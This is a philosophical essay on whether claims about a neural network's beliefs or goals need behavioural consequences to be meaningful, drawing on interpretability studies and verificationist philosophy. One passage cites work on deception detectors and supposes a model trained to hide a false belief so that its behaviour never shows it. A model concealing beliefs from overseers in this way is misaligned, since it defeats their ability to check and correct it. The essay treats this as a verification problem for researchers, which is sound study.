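# Must claims about a neural network's goals or beliefs predict behaviour to mean anything?

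## What is claimed when a network is said to have a belief or a goal

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network and report what they find. Some reports are mechanical ("this component copies a word from earlier in the text"). Others describe the network in the terms people use for one another, such as knowing the answer, believing a statement or having a goal. A statement of either kind is an interpretability claim if it is based on examining the network's insides. Philosophers and researchers disagree about whether such a claim means anything if its truth would make no difference to what the network ever does.

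A network's answer to a question can conflict with what a classifier indicates from its internal states. In an early example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a language model assigned a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while a classifier on its internal states favoured "no". It is not obvious what someone would be claiming if they reported that such a network believes one thing and says another.

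### Looking inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring the error and nudging each weight in the direction that reduces it. After training, the weights stay fixed. In a language model, the function takes a text and returns a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A network's observed behaviour is the set of outputs it has given, while its complete behaviour is the outputs it would give to every possible input. Nobody will ever try most of those inputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. Two networks with the same complete behaviour are behaviourally equivalent, even if their weights differ.

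Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. Most current language models are transformers, in which a stack of layers passes along a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer adds its own contribution to the list (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that a network's lasting beliefs would be in its weights, and its currently active judgements in its activations. He takes this distinction from human psychology, where a lasting belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, persists even while the person is asleep.

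A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a network's activations. It usually computes the probability that a statement is false as σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the researcher fits w and b on statements with known labels. If the probe sorts new statements correctly, the information is decodable. This does not show that the network uses the information, in the sense that its output depends on it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe can succeed by detecting a different property that correlates with the intended one.

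An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights, made to see how the output changes. A researcher may delete some activations, replace them with activations from a run on a different input, or add a chosen quantity to them. Chalmers describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to find the activity that went with a black tile on the square e4. When they changed it to the activity that went with a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile better. This is evidence that the network uses that activity to choose its moves, which a probe alone cannot provide.

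### A network that answers yes 1,200 times

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights. The model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. In half the problems it did, and in the other half a single edit to the conclusion's meaning had made it invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it was right on exactly half the problems. Yet a probe on its eighteenth layer, trained only on problems with other logical structures, scored the valid conclusion above the invalid one in about 96% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

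The team then looked for the reason the verdict did not reach the model's answers. The model could answer only YES or NO, and it chose YES whenever the margin m, the score for YES minus the score for NO, was above zero. The margin was higher for the valid conclusion in about 89% of pairs, so most of what the probe could read was present in the model's own scores. But the margin was above zero for every problem, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. The cut-off was in the wrong place, so the model always answered YES and its answers did not reflect the difference.

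*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), by Park, Pyun and Jo, reports disagreements between a probe's output and the model's answer in five models, on tests of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and bias.

### Belief and goal

To say that a network has a belief is to claim more than that a probe can decode something from it. A belief, in the ordinary sense, is supposed to fit the facts, and someone who discovers that it does not is expected to give it up. Beliefs also guide action. An agent with a goal does what it expects to bring the goal about, and switches to other means when its expectations change. The same content can be believed or held as a goal. Chalmers remarks that it matters a great deal whether an AI system believes that an earthquake has occurred or has an earthquake as its goal, and a probe that merely detects the concept "earthquake"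 does not show which is the case.

Philosophers often define belief and desire together. On a formula in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, so a belief alone predicts no particular behaviour. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad: knowing any two allows a reasonable guess at the third. For example, a network that believes a statement is false will answer "false" if its goal is to inform the questioner, but may well answer "true" if its goal is to agree with the questioner. Observers can usually assume an animal's goals, such as food, safety and mates, and infer its beliefs from its actions, but Smith and colleagues note that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain,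 which leaves only its actions to reason from.

For this reason, a mismatch between a probe and a network's answer is weak grounds for saying that the network conceals a belief. Liu and colleagues sorted the mismatches in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, across three sets of questions. In most cases, either the probe or the model's answer had low confidence, or the two did well on different questions. Only one set had a significant number of cases where the probe was right and the model wrong, both with high confidence, and the probe also made many errors on that set.

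### The argument in four steps

Suppose, though, that a researcher has excellent grounds for saying that one network has a belief and another lacks it. One argument concludes that this may still be an empty thing to say:

1. A difference of meaning must be a difference in possible observation.
2. For beliefs and goals, the relevant observation is behaviour.
3. Two networks can share their complete behaviour and differ inside.
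4. So to say that only one of them has the belief says nothing.

The first step is a form of the verification criterion, the rule that a factual statement has meaning only if some possible observation would be evidence for or against it.

The second step has defenders among people who work on language models. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set out a similar position under the name interpretationism and build a test on it, without taking a stand on whether it is the right account of belief. But the step is stronger than it looks, because it counts only behaviour. Smith and colleagues allow that an explicit inner representation might be sufficient for a belief, though not necessary, and if it is sufficient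 then behaviour is not all that counts. *AI Wellbeing* describes accounts on which a belief consists of dispositions to enter other mental states as well as to act. Chalmers contrasts Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who both asked in the 1970s how one might work out a stranger's beliefs from scratch. Davidson gave the interpreter only the facts about behaviour, while Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts. Chalmers reports that the behaviour-only programmes have gradually fallen out of favour.

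The third step is the least controversial. Many different procedures can carry out the same task, so success at a task does not reveal how a network achieves it, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. For example, two artificial networks could each answer "true" whenever their margin is above zero. Network A computes a verdict v on each statement, +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. It adds v to the margin and subtracts it again in a later layer, so its final margin is always 0.5 + v − v = 0.5. Network B has a constant margin of 0.5 and computes no verdict. Both answer "true" to every possible input. Does A, and only A, register that a false statement is false?

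According to the fourth step, a yes answer to that question has no content. This conclusion applies only to comparisons between behaviourally equivalent networks. It does not affect the claim that both have a belief or that neither does.

### Five things a claim might predict

"Behaviour" and "possible observation" can each mean several things, and how strong the argument is depends on which meaning is used. An interpretability claim might predict observed outputs, outputs on any possible input, outputs under intervention, outputs after further training, or readings of activations. Networks A and B compare as follows on these predictions.

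| What the claim predicts | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outputs | "true" every time | "true" every time |
| Outputs on any possible input | "true" every time | "true" every time |
| Outputs when a researcher disables the subtraction of v | "false" for false statements | nothing to disable; still "true" |
| Outputs after training on labelled statements | can improve by weakening the subtraction | has to acquire the verdict first |
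| Readings of activations | a probe can read v | no verdict to read |

Observed outputs are a poor standard for what a claim means, because the meaning would then depend on which tests somebody happened to run. On the 1,200 logic problems, Qwen3-0.6B's outputs are the same as those of a program that always prints YES. Larger samples do not remove the problem. *Inside-Out* (2025), by Gekhman and colleagues, reports questions for which a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, even though a method that scores answers from the model's internal states ranked that answer above every incorrect candidate.

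The same small model looks quite different from a program that prints YES when we consider all possible inputs. When Villuri and colleagues put four worked examples before each problem, the model's accuracy rose to 81%, and when they let it write out its reasoning first, to 90%. The second figure is weaker evidence about what was already in the model, because the written reasoning may add new computation. The claim that the model registers which conclusions are valid therefore has consequences for its behaviour, though not on the plain questions. Smolin and Wilder turn this kind of prediction into a method. They give a model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases, in medicine, a game of hidden roles and social science. From some of the responses they infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and use it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions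 ranked the held-out responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons.

Whether a model's output reveals its verdict on the plain questions also depends on what counts as output. The verdict is mostly visible in the scores the model assigns to possible words, even without a probe, but not in the word shown on the screen. How much a probe adds to those scores depends on the questions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), methods based on output probabilities did about as well as internal readings on standard question sets, but far worse on a set built around popular misconceptions, where models confidently give the wrong answer.

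Interventions immediately distinguish A from B, although no input could. The evidence for Qwen3-0.6B is less direct. When Villuri and colleagues shifted the cut-off by a single number, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. But this changed the rule for turning scores into an answer and did not change the activations, and they say they did not test the effect of steering the threshold from inside the model.

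Further training is harder to interpret, because it can add information to a network as well as bring out what is already there. Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs and compared its new answers with a probe on the original model. The new answers were more accurate than the probe on two sets of questions, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points, and less accurate on the third, by 1.7 points. An improvement like this could mean that the model had the information all along or that it has just learned it.

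Readings of activations pose the greatest difficulty for the argument. If they count as possible observations, A and B differ observably, so the first step allows the claim that they differ, and the argument depends entirely on the second. Its defender then needs a reason to exclude an observation that anyone with access to the network can make. In the human case there was a practical excuse, since nobody could inspect a brain in the necessary detail, but Chalmers points out that near-complete knowledge of the inner workings is available for artificial networks. This shows that a report of what the probe finds in A has content, though not that "belief" is the right word for the finding.

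### Meaning and evidence

It is easy to confuse a requirement on meaning with a requirement on evidence. The requirement on meaning is that a claim must imply some difference in behaviour to mean anything. The requirement on evidence is weaker: people should check a claim against behaviour before believing it. The four-step argument needs the requirement on meaning, but much of what researchers say in favour of behavioural tests supports only the requirement on evidence. Williams and colleagues, for instance, argue that an account of a network's parts gains explanatory force only when observed effects on the system's outputs confirm what the parts do. This is advice about how to establish such an account, and someone can follow it while granting that an unconfirmed account is intelligible.

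The probe on Qwen3-0.6B illustrates the difference. Villuri and colleagues retrained it with the premises removed from the model's input, and it still ranked about 82% of pairs correctly, against 96% with the premises in place. Much of the signal therefore reflected how plausible the conclusion sounded rather than whether it followed from the premises. This is a good reason to doubt that the probe detects a judgement about validity, but anyone who doubts it must already understand what detecting such a judgement would mean.

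The two requirements also lead to different conclusions about a problem that Smith and colleagues raise. Suppose developers train a false belief into a model, then train the model to hide it so well that its behaviour no longer shows it. The problem is how to verify that the belief is there. Under the requirement on evidence, this is a hard question that may remain unanswered, and Smith and colleagues suggest working with beliefs that still affect behaviour indirectly, such as a belief about the user's gender that shapes the model's advice. Under the requirement on meaning, there would be nothing to verify if the concealment extended to every possible input.

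One can also reject the strong requirement and still think that some questions about belief have no answer. Smith and colleagues give the example of a man who arrives at his office and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe that he left it on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface or other. They doubt that there is always a fact about which of these he believes, since all three may predict the same behaviour in the situations that matter. They take this as a limit on how precisely anyone can state the content of a belief, and explicitly decline to conclude that beliefs are meaningless.

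## The rule that a difference of meaning must be a difference in possible observation

The argument's first step comes from philosophers, who proposed it to end disputes that no evidence could settle and then spent decades trying to state it exactly.

### Peirce's diamond

Charles Sanders Peirce gave an early version of this rule in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), as a method for clarifying ideas. He held that our idea of an object is just our idea of the effects it would have that might conceivably matter in practice, so no distinction of meaning can consist in anything but "a possible difference of practice". He applied the rule to the Catholic doctrine that consecrated wine is literally blood, although it keeps every perceptible quality of wine. Peirce thought that if Catholics and Protestants expect exactly the same effects on the senses, now and later, they only imagine that they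 disagree.

Networks A and B both answer "true" to every input, although only A computes a verdict and then cancels it. Someone who sees only their outputs could dismiss A's cancelled verdict for the same reason as the blood that tastes of wine. Whether the comparison is fair depends on which effects count, and Peirce changed his mind about that.

Peirce's example was hardness. In 1878 he wrote that to call a thing hard is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. He then imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there, untouched, until it burns up, and said there would be "no falsity" in calling it soft. He thought that what would have happened in circumstances that never arose was not a question of fact, but only of how to arrange the facts most clearly. This fits badly with another passage in the same paper, where he identifies the meaning of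 a thought with the habits it produces. He says there that a habit depends on how it might lead someone to act in any possible circumstances, however improbable.

Peirce later withdrew his answer about the diamond. In *Issues of Pragmaticism* (1905), he objected to his own suggestion that the untouched diamond's hardness was merely a matter of naming, and complained of "the abominable falsehood in the word MERELY". He now held that the question was whether it would have been wise to adopt a plan that depended on the diamond's resisting a scratch. What actually happened to the diamond does not answer that question. Legg and Misak, in *Charles Sanders Peirce on Necessity*, quote a manuscript in which he calls his earlier view a "grievous error" because he had thought that what would be could be reduced to what will be. On their reading, his maxim translates a term into statements about what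 would occur under certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances come about. For example, a table is hard partly because a dinner plate would not fall through it if someone were to rest one there.

The correction widens what "conceivable" covers. On the 1878 treatment of the diamond, an untried input is like a scratch that nobody makes, so there is no fact about how the network would have answered it. On the later view there is such a fact for every input, so complete behaviour is as real as observed behaviour. The circumstances that might arise also include changes to the network itself, so there is a fact about what A would answer if someone disabled its subtraction. Such facts matter in practice, because a developer can repair A by removing one component but cannot repair B that way. By Peirce's later standard, then, A and B differ even if nobody ever alters them, just as a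 diamond differs from a softer stone even if nobody scratches either.

Peirce might still have denied that the difference between them is a difference of belief, because in 1878 he held that beliefs differ only if they give rise to different modes of action. But that is a view about the nature of belief, which belongs to the argument's second step, and someone can accept his maxim about meaning without accepting it.

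### Ayer's search for an exact criterion

Peirce's rule compares two ideas, but the logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s, wanted a test that would apply to a single statement and separate science from metaphysics. A. J. Ayer brought their programme to English-speaking readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that a statement is literally senseless if it is not a tautology and no possible experience would be relevant to its truth or falsehood. One of his examples was the philosopher F. H. Bradley's remark that the Absolute enters into evolution and progress but is itself incapable of them.

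Ayer required only that a test be possible in principle. When he wrote, no rocket could take anyone to see whether there were mountains on the far side of the moon, but he knew which observations would settle the question. A Soviet spacecraft photographed the far side in 1959, but nobody thinks claims about mountains there were meaningless before then. Anyone who wants to count a network's complete behaviour as observable must also accept tests that are possible only in principle, since nobody could try every input. They then cannot exclude readings of activations as impractical, because researchers take such readings routinely.

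The rule was hard to state exactly. If a statement has meaning only when some finite set of observation statements would entail it, then "arsenic is poisonous" and scientific laws in general have no meaning, because they cover an unlimited number of cases. *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), a set of lecture notes that draws on a history by the philosopher Scott Soames, discusses the obvious repairs. Requiring that a statement could be conclusively refuted excludes "there is at least one red swan", because no finite number of white swans refutes it. Accepting either proof or refutation still excludes statements that combine "every" with "some". An example about networks would be "for every question there is a wording that gets the right answer out of this model". If there is no limit on the number or length of questions and wordings, a finite set of observations can neither prove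 nor refute this statement, because some questions will remain untested and an untried wording might always work.

Ayer therefore required only that some observation be relevant to whether a statement is true. In 1936 he counted a statement as factual if, combined with other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises do not entail alone. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that every statement passes this test, because nothing restricts the other premises. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" passes because, combined with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red", it entails "this is red", which the added premise does not entail alone.

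For the second edition, in 1946, Ayer restricted the premises by means of two definitions:

- A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with one or more observation statements it entails a further observation statement that they do not entail alone.
- A statement is indirectly verifiable if together with certain other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement (an observation statement, for instance) that those premises do not entail alone. Each of the other premises must be analytic, meaning true by virtue of the meanings of its words, or directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

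Under the new definition, a statement that is not analytic has factual meaning if and only if it is verifiable in one of these two ways. This blocks Berlin's example, unless someone can first show that his added premise is verifiable.

Carl Hempel, a positivist who became a critic of the programme, objected that the rule still lets in nonsense as part of a larger sentence. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" entails "this is red", so it passes the test. If a sentence has meaning exactly when it is true or false, the conjunction must be true or false. Suppose the thing is red. Then "the Absolute is lazy" must be true if the conjunction is true and false if the conjunction is false, so it has a truth value and therefore a meaning. A defender could reply that only the conjunction has passed the test, and that each part must pass separately.

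### Church's proof

In a review published in 1949, the logician Alonzo Church gave an argument that this reply does not touch. Let S be any statement at all, and let O1, O2 and O3 be three observation statements, none of which entails either of the others. Church built a compound statement from them:

K = (not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

The proof then goes as follows.

1. K is directly verifiable. If O1 is true, the first half of K is false, so the second half must be true, and it includes O3. K and O1 therefore entail O3, which O1 alone does not.
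2. If S is true, the second half of K is false, so the first half must be true, and it includes O2. K and S therefore entail O2.
3. Suppose that K alone does not entail O2. Then S, combined with a directly verifiable premise, entails an observation statement that the premise alone does not entail, so S is indirectly verifiable.
4. Suppose instead that K alone does entail O2. Then each half of K entails it, including (O3 and not-S). So not-S together with O3 entails O2, which O3 alone does not, and not-S is directly verifiable.

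Either S or its negation passes, whatever S is about. For example, let O1 be "the lamp is lit", O2 "the bell is ringing", O3 "the door is open" and S "the Absolute is lazy". K is then the statement that either the lamp is unlit and the bell is ringing, or the door is open and the Absolute is not lazy. Anyone who accepts K and sees that the lamp is lit can infer that the door is open, so K is an empirical statement by Ayer's definition. Anyone who accepts both K and S can infer that the bell is ringing.

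People ordinarily take a statement to be meaningful exactly when its negation is, so the 1946 criterion excludes nothing. This weakens the four-step argument, which concludes that "A registers that the statement is false, and B does not" is meaningless, and so depends on a criterion that this statement fails. Ayer's criterion cannot fill that role, because at least one of the statement and its negation must pass it. Church's proof concerns only one definition and does not show that no better one exists. But someone who calls an interpretability claim meaningless needs a rule that excludes the claim without also excluding scientific laws or statements about electrons, and the best-known attempt at an exact rule did not provide one.

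### Statements face observation in groups

Ayer wrote that an observation never conclusively refutes a hypothesis, because the refutation assumes that certain conditions hold, and they may not. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. Quine used a similar idea to argue that statements about the world are tested as a group rather than one at a time. When a prediction fails, something in the group has to change, but neither logic nor the observation determines what.

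Claims about belief are a clear case. Consider these statements about a language model:

- B: the network believes p.
- G: its goal is to answer truthfully.
- C: it understands the question and can turn its verdict into the right word.
- O: asked whether p is true, it answers "yes".

B, G and C together entail O, but B alone entails nothing about the output. If the answer is "no", it follows only that at least one of B, G and C is false. Qwen3-0.6B's constant YES, for example, was due to the cut-off, which belongs under C, so it would have been wrong to blame B automatically.

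Predictions about evidence from inside a network also depend on further assumptions. The claim that a network believes p predicts a probe's reading only on the assumption that the probe tracks belief in p and not, say, how plausible p sounds. A researcher who gets a different reading from the one predicted can reject either the claim or the assumption about the probe.

It is therefore unreasonable to require "the network believes p" to predict behaviour on its own, since no statement about a person's beliefs would meet that requirement either. The rule about observation has to apply to groups of statements that cover goals and competence as well as beliefs.

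Quine's point does not distinguish A from B, though. Their outputs are the same, so any combination of beliefs, goals and competence that correctly predicts all of A's outputs also predicts all of B's. A defender of the four-step argument can therefore restate the first step for groups of statements and still say that the two networks do not differ in their outputs. Quine's point has more force as advice about evidence. If an interpreter is free to adjust the claim about goals whenever the claim about beliefs seems to predict the wrong output, outputs will seldom count strongly against the claim about beliefs, so it helps to have an independent way of finding out the network's goals.

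Quine also objected to the term "analytic", which Ayer's definition uses because it admits analytic statements as premises. Quine argued that every attempt to explain the term relies on some notion, such as sameness of meaning, that needs explaining just as much. If he was right, Ayer was defining meaning with a term that already presupposes it.

### Removing the inner terms

A theorem in logic seems to offer the defender a better argument. A theory's vocabulary can be divided into observational terms and the rest, which philosophers call theoretical. In 1953 William Craig proved that, if a mechanical procedure can list everything the theory entails, another theory using only the observational terms has exactly the same observational consequences. Its axioms are also decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can tell whether any given sentence is one of them.

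Let O1, O2, O3 and so on be the original theory's observational consequences, in the order the procedure lists them. The axioms of the new theory are O1, (O2 and O2), (O3 and O3 and O3) and so on, with each consequence repeated as many times as its place in the list. The repetition adds no content, but it makes it possible to check whether a given sentence is an axiom. If the sentence repeats some consequence 40 times, one runs the procedure to the fortieth item and checks whether that item is the repeated consequence.

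If only inputs and outputs count as observational, Craig's method can turn a theory of network A that mentions the verdict v into one that never mentions v but makes the same predictions about outputs. The new theory is in effect a very long list of statements such as "given this text, the network answers 'true'". The same method applied to a theory of network B yields a theory equivalent to this one. That v can be removed without losing any predictions raises the question of whether it contributed anything.

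Hempel's "The Theoretician's Dilemma" (1958) discusses the argument that science can manage without theoretical terms. According to this argument, terms that do not establish connections between observations serve no purpose, and a law that connects the observations directly could replace those that do. Hempel replied that the argument assumes too narrow a purpose for theories, since scientists also use them to make inferences that are only probable, and these may not be possible without the theoretical terms.

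One of his examples treats "white phosphorus" as a theoretical term. Suppose a theory states that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and ignites at about 30°C. The theory has no observational consequences beyond truths of logic, because it would still be true if nothing were white phosphorus. Craig's method therefore yields an empty theory. Yet a chemist who finds that a sample smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and burns the skin will infer that it is probably white phosphorus and keep it away from heat. The chemist uses the theoretical term to predict from these observations that the sample is likely to ignite at about 30°C.

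A claim about what a network registers can work the same way. Qwen3-0.6B's YES answers alone give no reason to expect that shifting its cut-off would make it more accurate. We do have a reason if we suppose that the model distinguishes valid from invalid conclusions and that something interferes with its answers.

Hempel's reply shows that people with limited data have good reason to talk about inner states. A defender of the four-step argument can grant this and point out that, in the case of A and B, someone who knows the complete behaviour has no further outputs to predict. On that view, v is a useful device for anyone who lacks the full list of outputs, but it describes nothing beyond that list.

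But there is a simpler reason why Craig's theorem cannot establish that conclusion. The theorem holds however we divide the vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms. If we count readings of activations as observational, the replacement theory keeps them, and the theories of A and B differ. We could also treat outputs as theoretical and eliminate them, while keeping every consequence about activations. Nobody would infer from this that talk of outputs is meaningless, so we shouldn't infer that other terms are meaningless because they can be eliminated in the same way.

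### Whether the criterion fails its own test

Critics, including Karl Popper, also asked whether the verification criterion meets its own standard. No observation seems to count for or against the statement that only statements open to observation have factual meaning. If so, the criterion is either true by definition or senseless. If it is instead a generalisation about which statements people find intelligible, it is probably false, since many people think they understand claims about God or about a thought that nobody could ever detect.

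Ayer, who had classed philosophical propositions as analytic from the start, later answered that the criterion was a definition. Hempel answered that it was a linguistic proposal, which people should judge by its adequacy and not by its truth. Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist in the Vienna group, described such proposals generally as replacing an inexact everyday concept with an exact one. He held that the replacement is good if it stays close enough to the original while being precise, fruitful and simple.

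This seems to me a sound answer to the charge of self-contradiction, but it is an expensive one for the four-step argument.

 

If "says nothing" just means "makes no difference to any output", then supporters of the claim about A and B already agree that it says nothing. But nobody has to adopt that definition, so to show that the claim is nonsense, the defender has to argue that the definition captures what goes wrong when someone talks nonsense. Carnap judged definitions partly by how fruitful they are, and one that discarded claims researchers can test by reading activations would not be very fruitful.

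The criterion could apply to sentences or to statements. An encyclopedia article, *Verifiability Principle*, distinguishes a sentence, which belongs to a language and is meaningful or not, from a statement, which is what someone expresses by using the sentence on a particular occasion. If the criterion applies to sentences, "it registers that this is false" passes easily, because outputs provide evidence in many of its uses, for example about a network that answers "false" to false claims. To exclude its use about A, the defender must apply the criterion to each statement separately, and then explain why familiar words stop making sense when someone applies them to a network that cancels its verdict.

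### A comparative rule

A more modest rule survives these objections, and it is close to Peirce's original wording: two rival claims should differ in some possible evidence. In terms of probability, let H1 and H2 be the rivals and K the background knowledge that both sides accept. Some possible observation E should then satisfy

P(E | H1, K) ≠ P(E | H2, K)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of H1 against H2 after observing E equal the odds beforehand multiplied by P(E | H1, K) / P(E | H2, K). If that ratio is 1 for every possible observation, no investigation could change the odds. That is a good reason to stop investigating, but it doesn't prove that H1 and H2 mean the same thing or that either is nonsense.

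The comparison also makes it harder to pass nonsense off as meaningful. Berlin's premise, "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red", is not part of the background that both sides accept. Hempel's conjunction, "this is red and the Absolute is lazy", leads to the same expectations as "this is red and the Absolute is not lazy", so comparing the two shows that the clause about the Absolute adds nothing to what we expect to observe.

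The claim "A computes a verdict and B does not" passes the rule, because probes and interventions could distinguish it from the claim that neither network computes one. Suppose, though, that someone makes an exact copy of A, with the same weights and the same activations on every input, and says that only the original really registers falsehood. This claim fails the rule, because no reading, intervention or further training would favour it over the claim that both do. Peirce's remarks about the wine seem to apply to a claim like this.

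Two researchers may agree about every activation in A and the result of every intervention, but one says that A registers the falsehood and the other says only that A computes a number, v, and subtracts it. Under the rule, their dispute may be about the word "registers" unless they can name evidence on which they would differ. They might find such evidence by asking whether anything else in the network uses v, or whether v changes when the network receives new information. A researcher who says that A has a belief, and not just that it computes v, needs to say which of these further facts the word "belief" adds.

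### Observation that is not behaviour

Even the strict criterion that Ayer rejected, on which observations must settle a statement conclusively, does not favour claims about behaviour over claims about the inside of a network. One reading is enough to verify "The value of v on this statement is −1", whereas verifying "A answers 'true' to every text of 100 tokens" takes about 10^470 observations. A general claim, such as that v is negative for false statements and positive for true ones, covers too many cases to prove conclusively, but so does "arsenic is poisonous", and Ayer's weaker test was meant to allow such generalisations.

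The positivists disagreed about what an observation statement reports. According to *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability*, the main candidates were sense data, meaning the immediate contents of experience, and material objects. On either view, a network's outputs are no more observable than its activations. If observation statements report sense data, a person has to infer both the network's answer and the value of an activation from experience. If they report material objects, a word on a screen and a number on a screen are equally good examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also check the activations by running the same input and comparing the numbers.

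A reading of v is a number, from which a belief must be inferred. The same is true of an output, which is a word, and inferring a belief from it takes assumptions about goals and competence. Hilary Putnam's imagined people, whose pain never shows in their behaviour but does show in their decoded brain waves, raise the same issue for human minds. Excluding the inner evidence altogether requires a separate premise about minds, such as logical behaviourism, the view that statements about beliefs and goals are really statements about actual and possible behaviour.

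## Beliefs and goals defined by everything a system would do

That premise is the argument's second step. In its strongest form, the premise is that beliefs and goals depend only on everything a system would do, so systems that would behave the same way in every situation have the same beliefs and goals, whatever is inside them.

### Excitement and a wooden support

Logical behaviourism applied the verification criterion to psychology. In *Psychology in Physical Language*, Carnap (1932) wrote that a sentence "says no more than what is testable about it", and he compared the sentences "Mr. A is now excited" and "This wooden support is very firm". On his account, the sentence about the support means that it has a physical structure that barely changes shape under a slight load. The sentence about Mr. A means that his body, and especially his nervous system, has a physical structure that disposes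 him to answer vehemently and move about in agitation when given certain stimuli. Carnap thought that positing a hidden excitement behind this structure was the same mistake as positing an occult force of firmness in the wood.

Hempel spelled out translations further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he treated "Paul has a toothache" as an abbreviation for a list of sentences about what Paul does, such as that he weeps and that he says "I have a toothache" when asked what is wrong.

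Carnap's version gives the second step only limited support, because the sentence about Mr. A describes a structure inside his body as well as his reactions. Carnap also expected psychologists to drop the reference to reactions eventually. Physicists could once define temperature only by what happens to mercury in contact with a body, but they now define it as the average kinetic energy of the body's molecules. Carnap wanted psychologists to make the same change once they knew enough about the nervous system. A definition in terms of internal structure could distinguish networks A and B, which react alike but have different structures.

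In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued from ordinary speech against what he called the official doctrine, on which "believing" names an episode in a private stream of consciousness that nobody else can inspect. If that were right, he argued, people could never be sure that they had applied such words correctly to one another, yet they do so successfully all the time. He compared the doctrine to the mistake of a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those things are organised. Ryle thought that a belief is likewise a disposition with many different manifestations, rather than an extra item behind what a person does and would do. On his view, explaining an action by a motive is like explaining that a glass broke because it was brittle.

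*Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, an essay on Ryle by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives a bank balance as an example of such a disposition. The bank will honour payments up to a certain amount, charge certain fees and dispense cash on request. It must keep track of all this somehow, but its customers do not need to know how. On this picture, A's cancelled verdict is like a detail of the bank's internal bookkeeping that has nothing to do with the balance.

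### The umbrella

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised an objection that many philosophers regard as decisive against translations like Hempel's. A belief that it might rain disposes people to carry an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, and a desire to stay dry does so only if they believe it might rain. Neither the belief nor the desire can therefore be defined in terms of actions without mentioning the other. The difficulty extends to sensations, since a person in pain who badly wants to hide it may act just like someone who feels none.

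Putnam's extreme case is an imaginary community of people who feel pain but never show it. Speaks (2006), in *Some objections to behaviorism*, explains why an imaginary case counts against a theory of actual minds. If pain is a pattern of behaviour, the connection between them is necessary, so pain without the pattern should be impossible even in imagination. A behaviourist who replies that Putnam has not described a coherent possibility is assuming the point in dispute, because most people seem to understand his story.

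The umbrella example does not refute the strongest form of the second step, because a behaviourist can assign all of a system's beliefs and goals at once, much as Quine tested statements in groups. A system then believes p if p belongs to the full list of beliefs and goals that best fits its complete behaviour. No belief has its own list of actions on this account, but A and B still have the same beliefs and goals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a behaviourist who takes this approach gives up the hope of replacing talk of beliefs with talk of mere motions and noises.

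Paralysis raises a different problem, because a completely paralysed person can want to move though no input will produce a movement. Behaviourists can reply that such a person would move if able to, and that they can describe the cause of the disability, such as a severed spinal cord, in physical terms. This reply is reasonable, but it would also allow A's verdict to count as a belief. The subtraction in A's later layer is a physical cause that behaviourists can specify without mentioning beliefs, and without it A would answer "false" to false statements. A behaviourist who allows "would move if the spinal cord were intact" needs a reason to disallow "would answer 'false' if the subtraction were absent". Both conditions involve a change to the system's insides, so that cannot be the reason.

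### Dennett's patterns

Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known modern relative of this view. Someone who takes this stance towards a system treats it as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

It may sound as if beliefs are then only a convenience for the person making predictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that they are more than that, and begins with pictures made of dots. A picture has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so that five black bars appear. It takes 900 bits to transmit the picture dot by dot, and far fewer to describe the bars. If a printing fault has changed some dots, the sender can add a list of exceptions.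 By a standard result in information theory, when a random share q of the dots is wrong, an efficient list takes about 900 × H(q) bits, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

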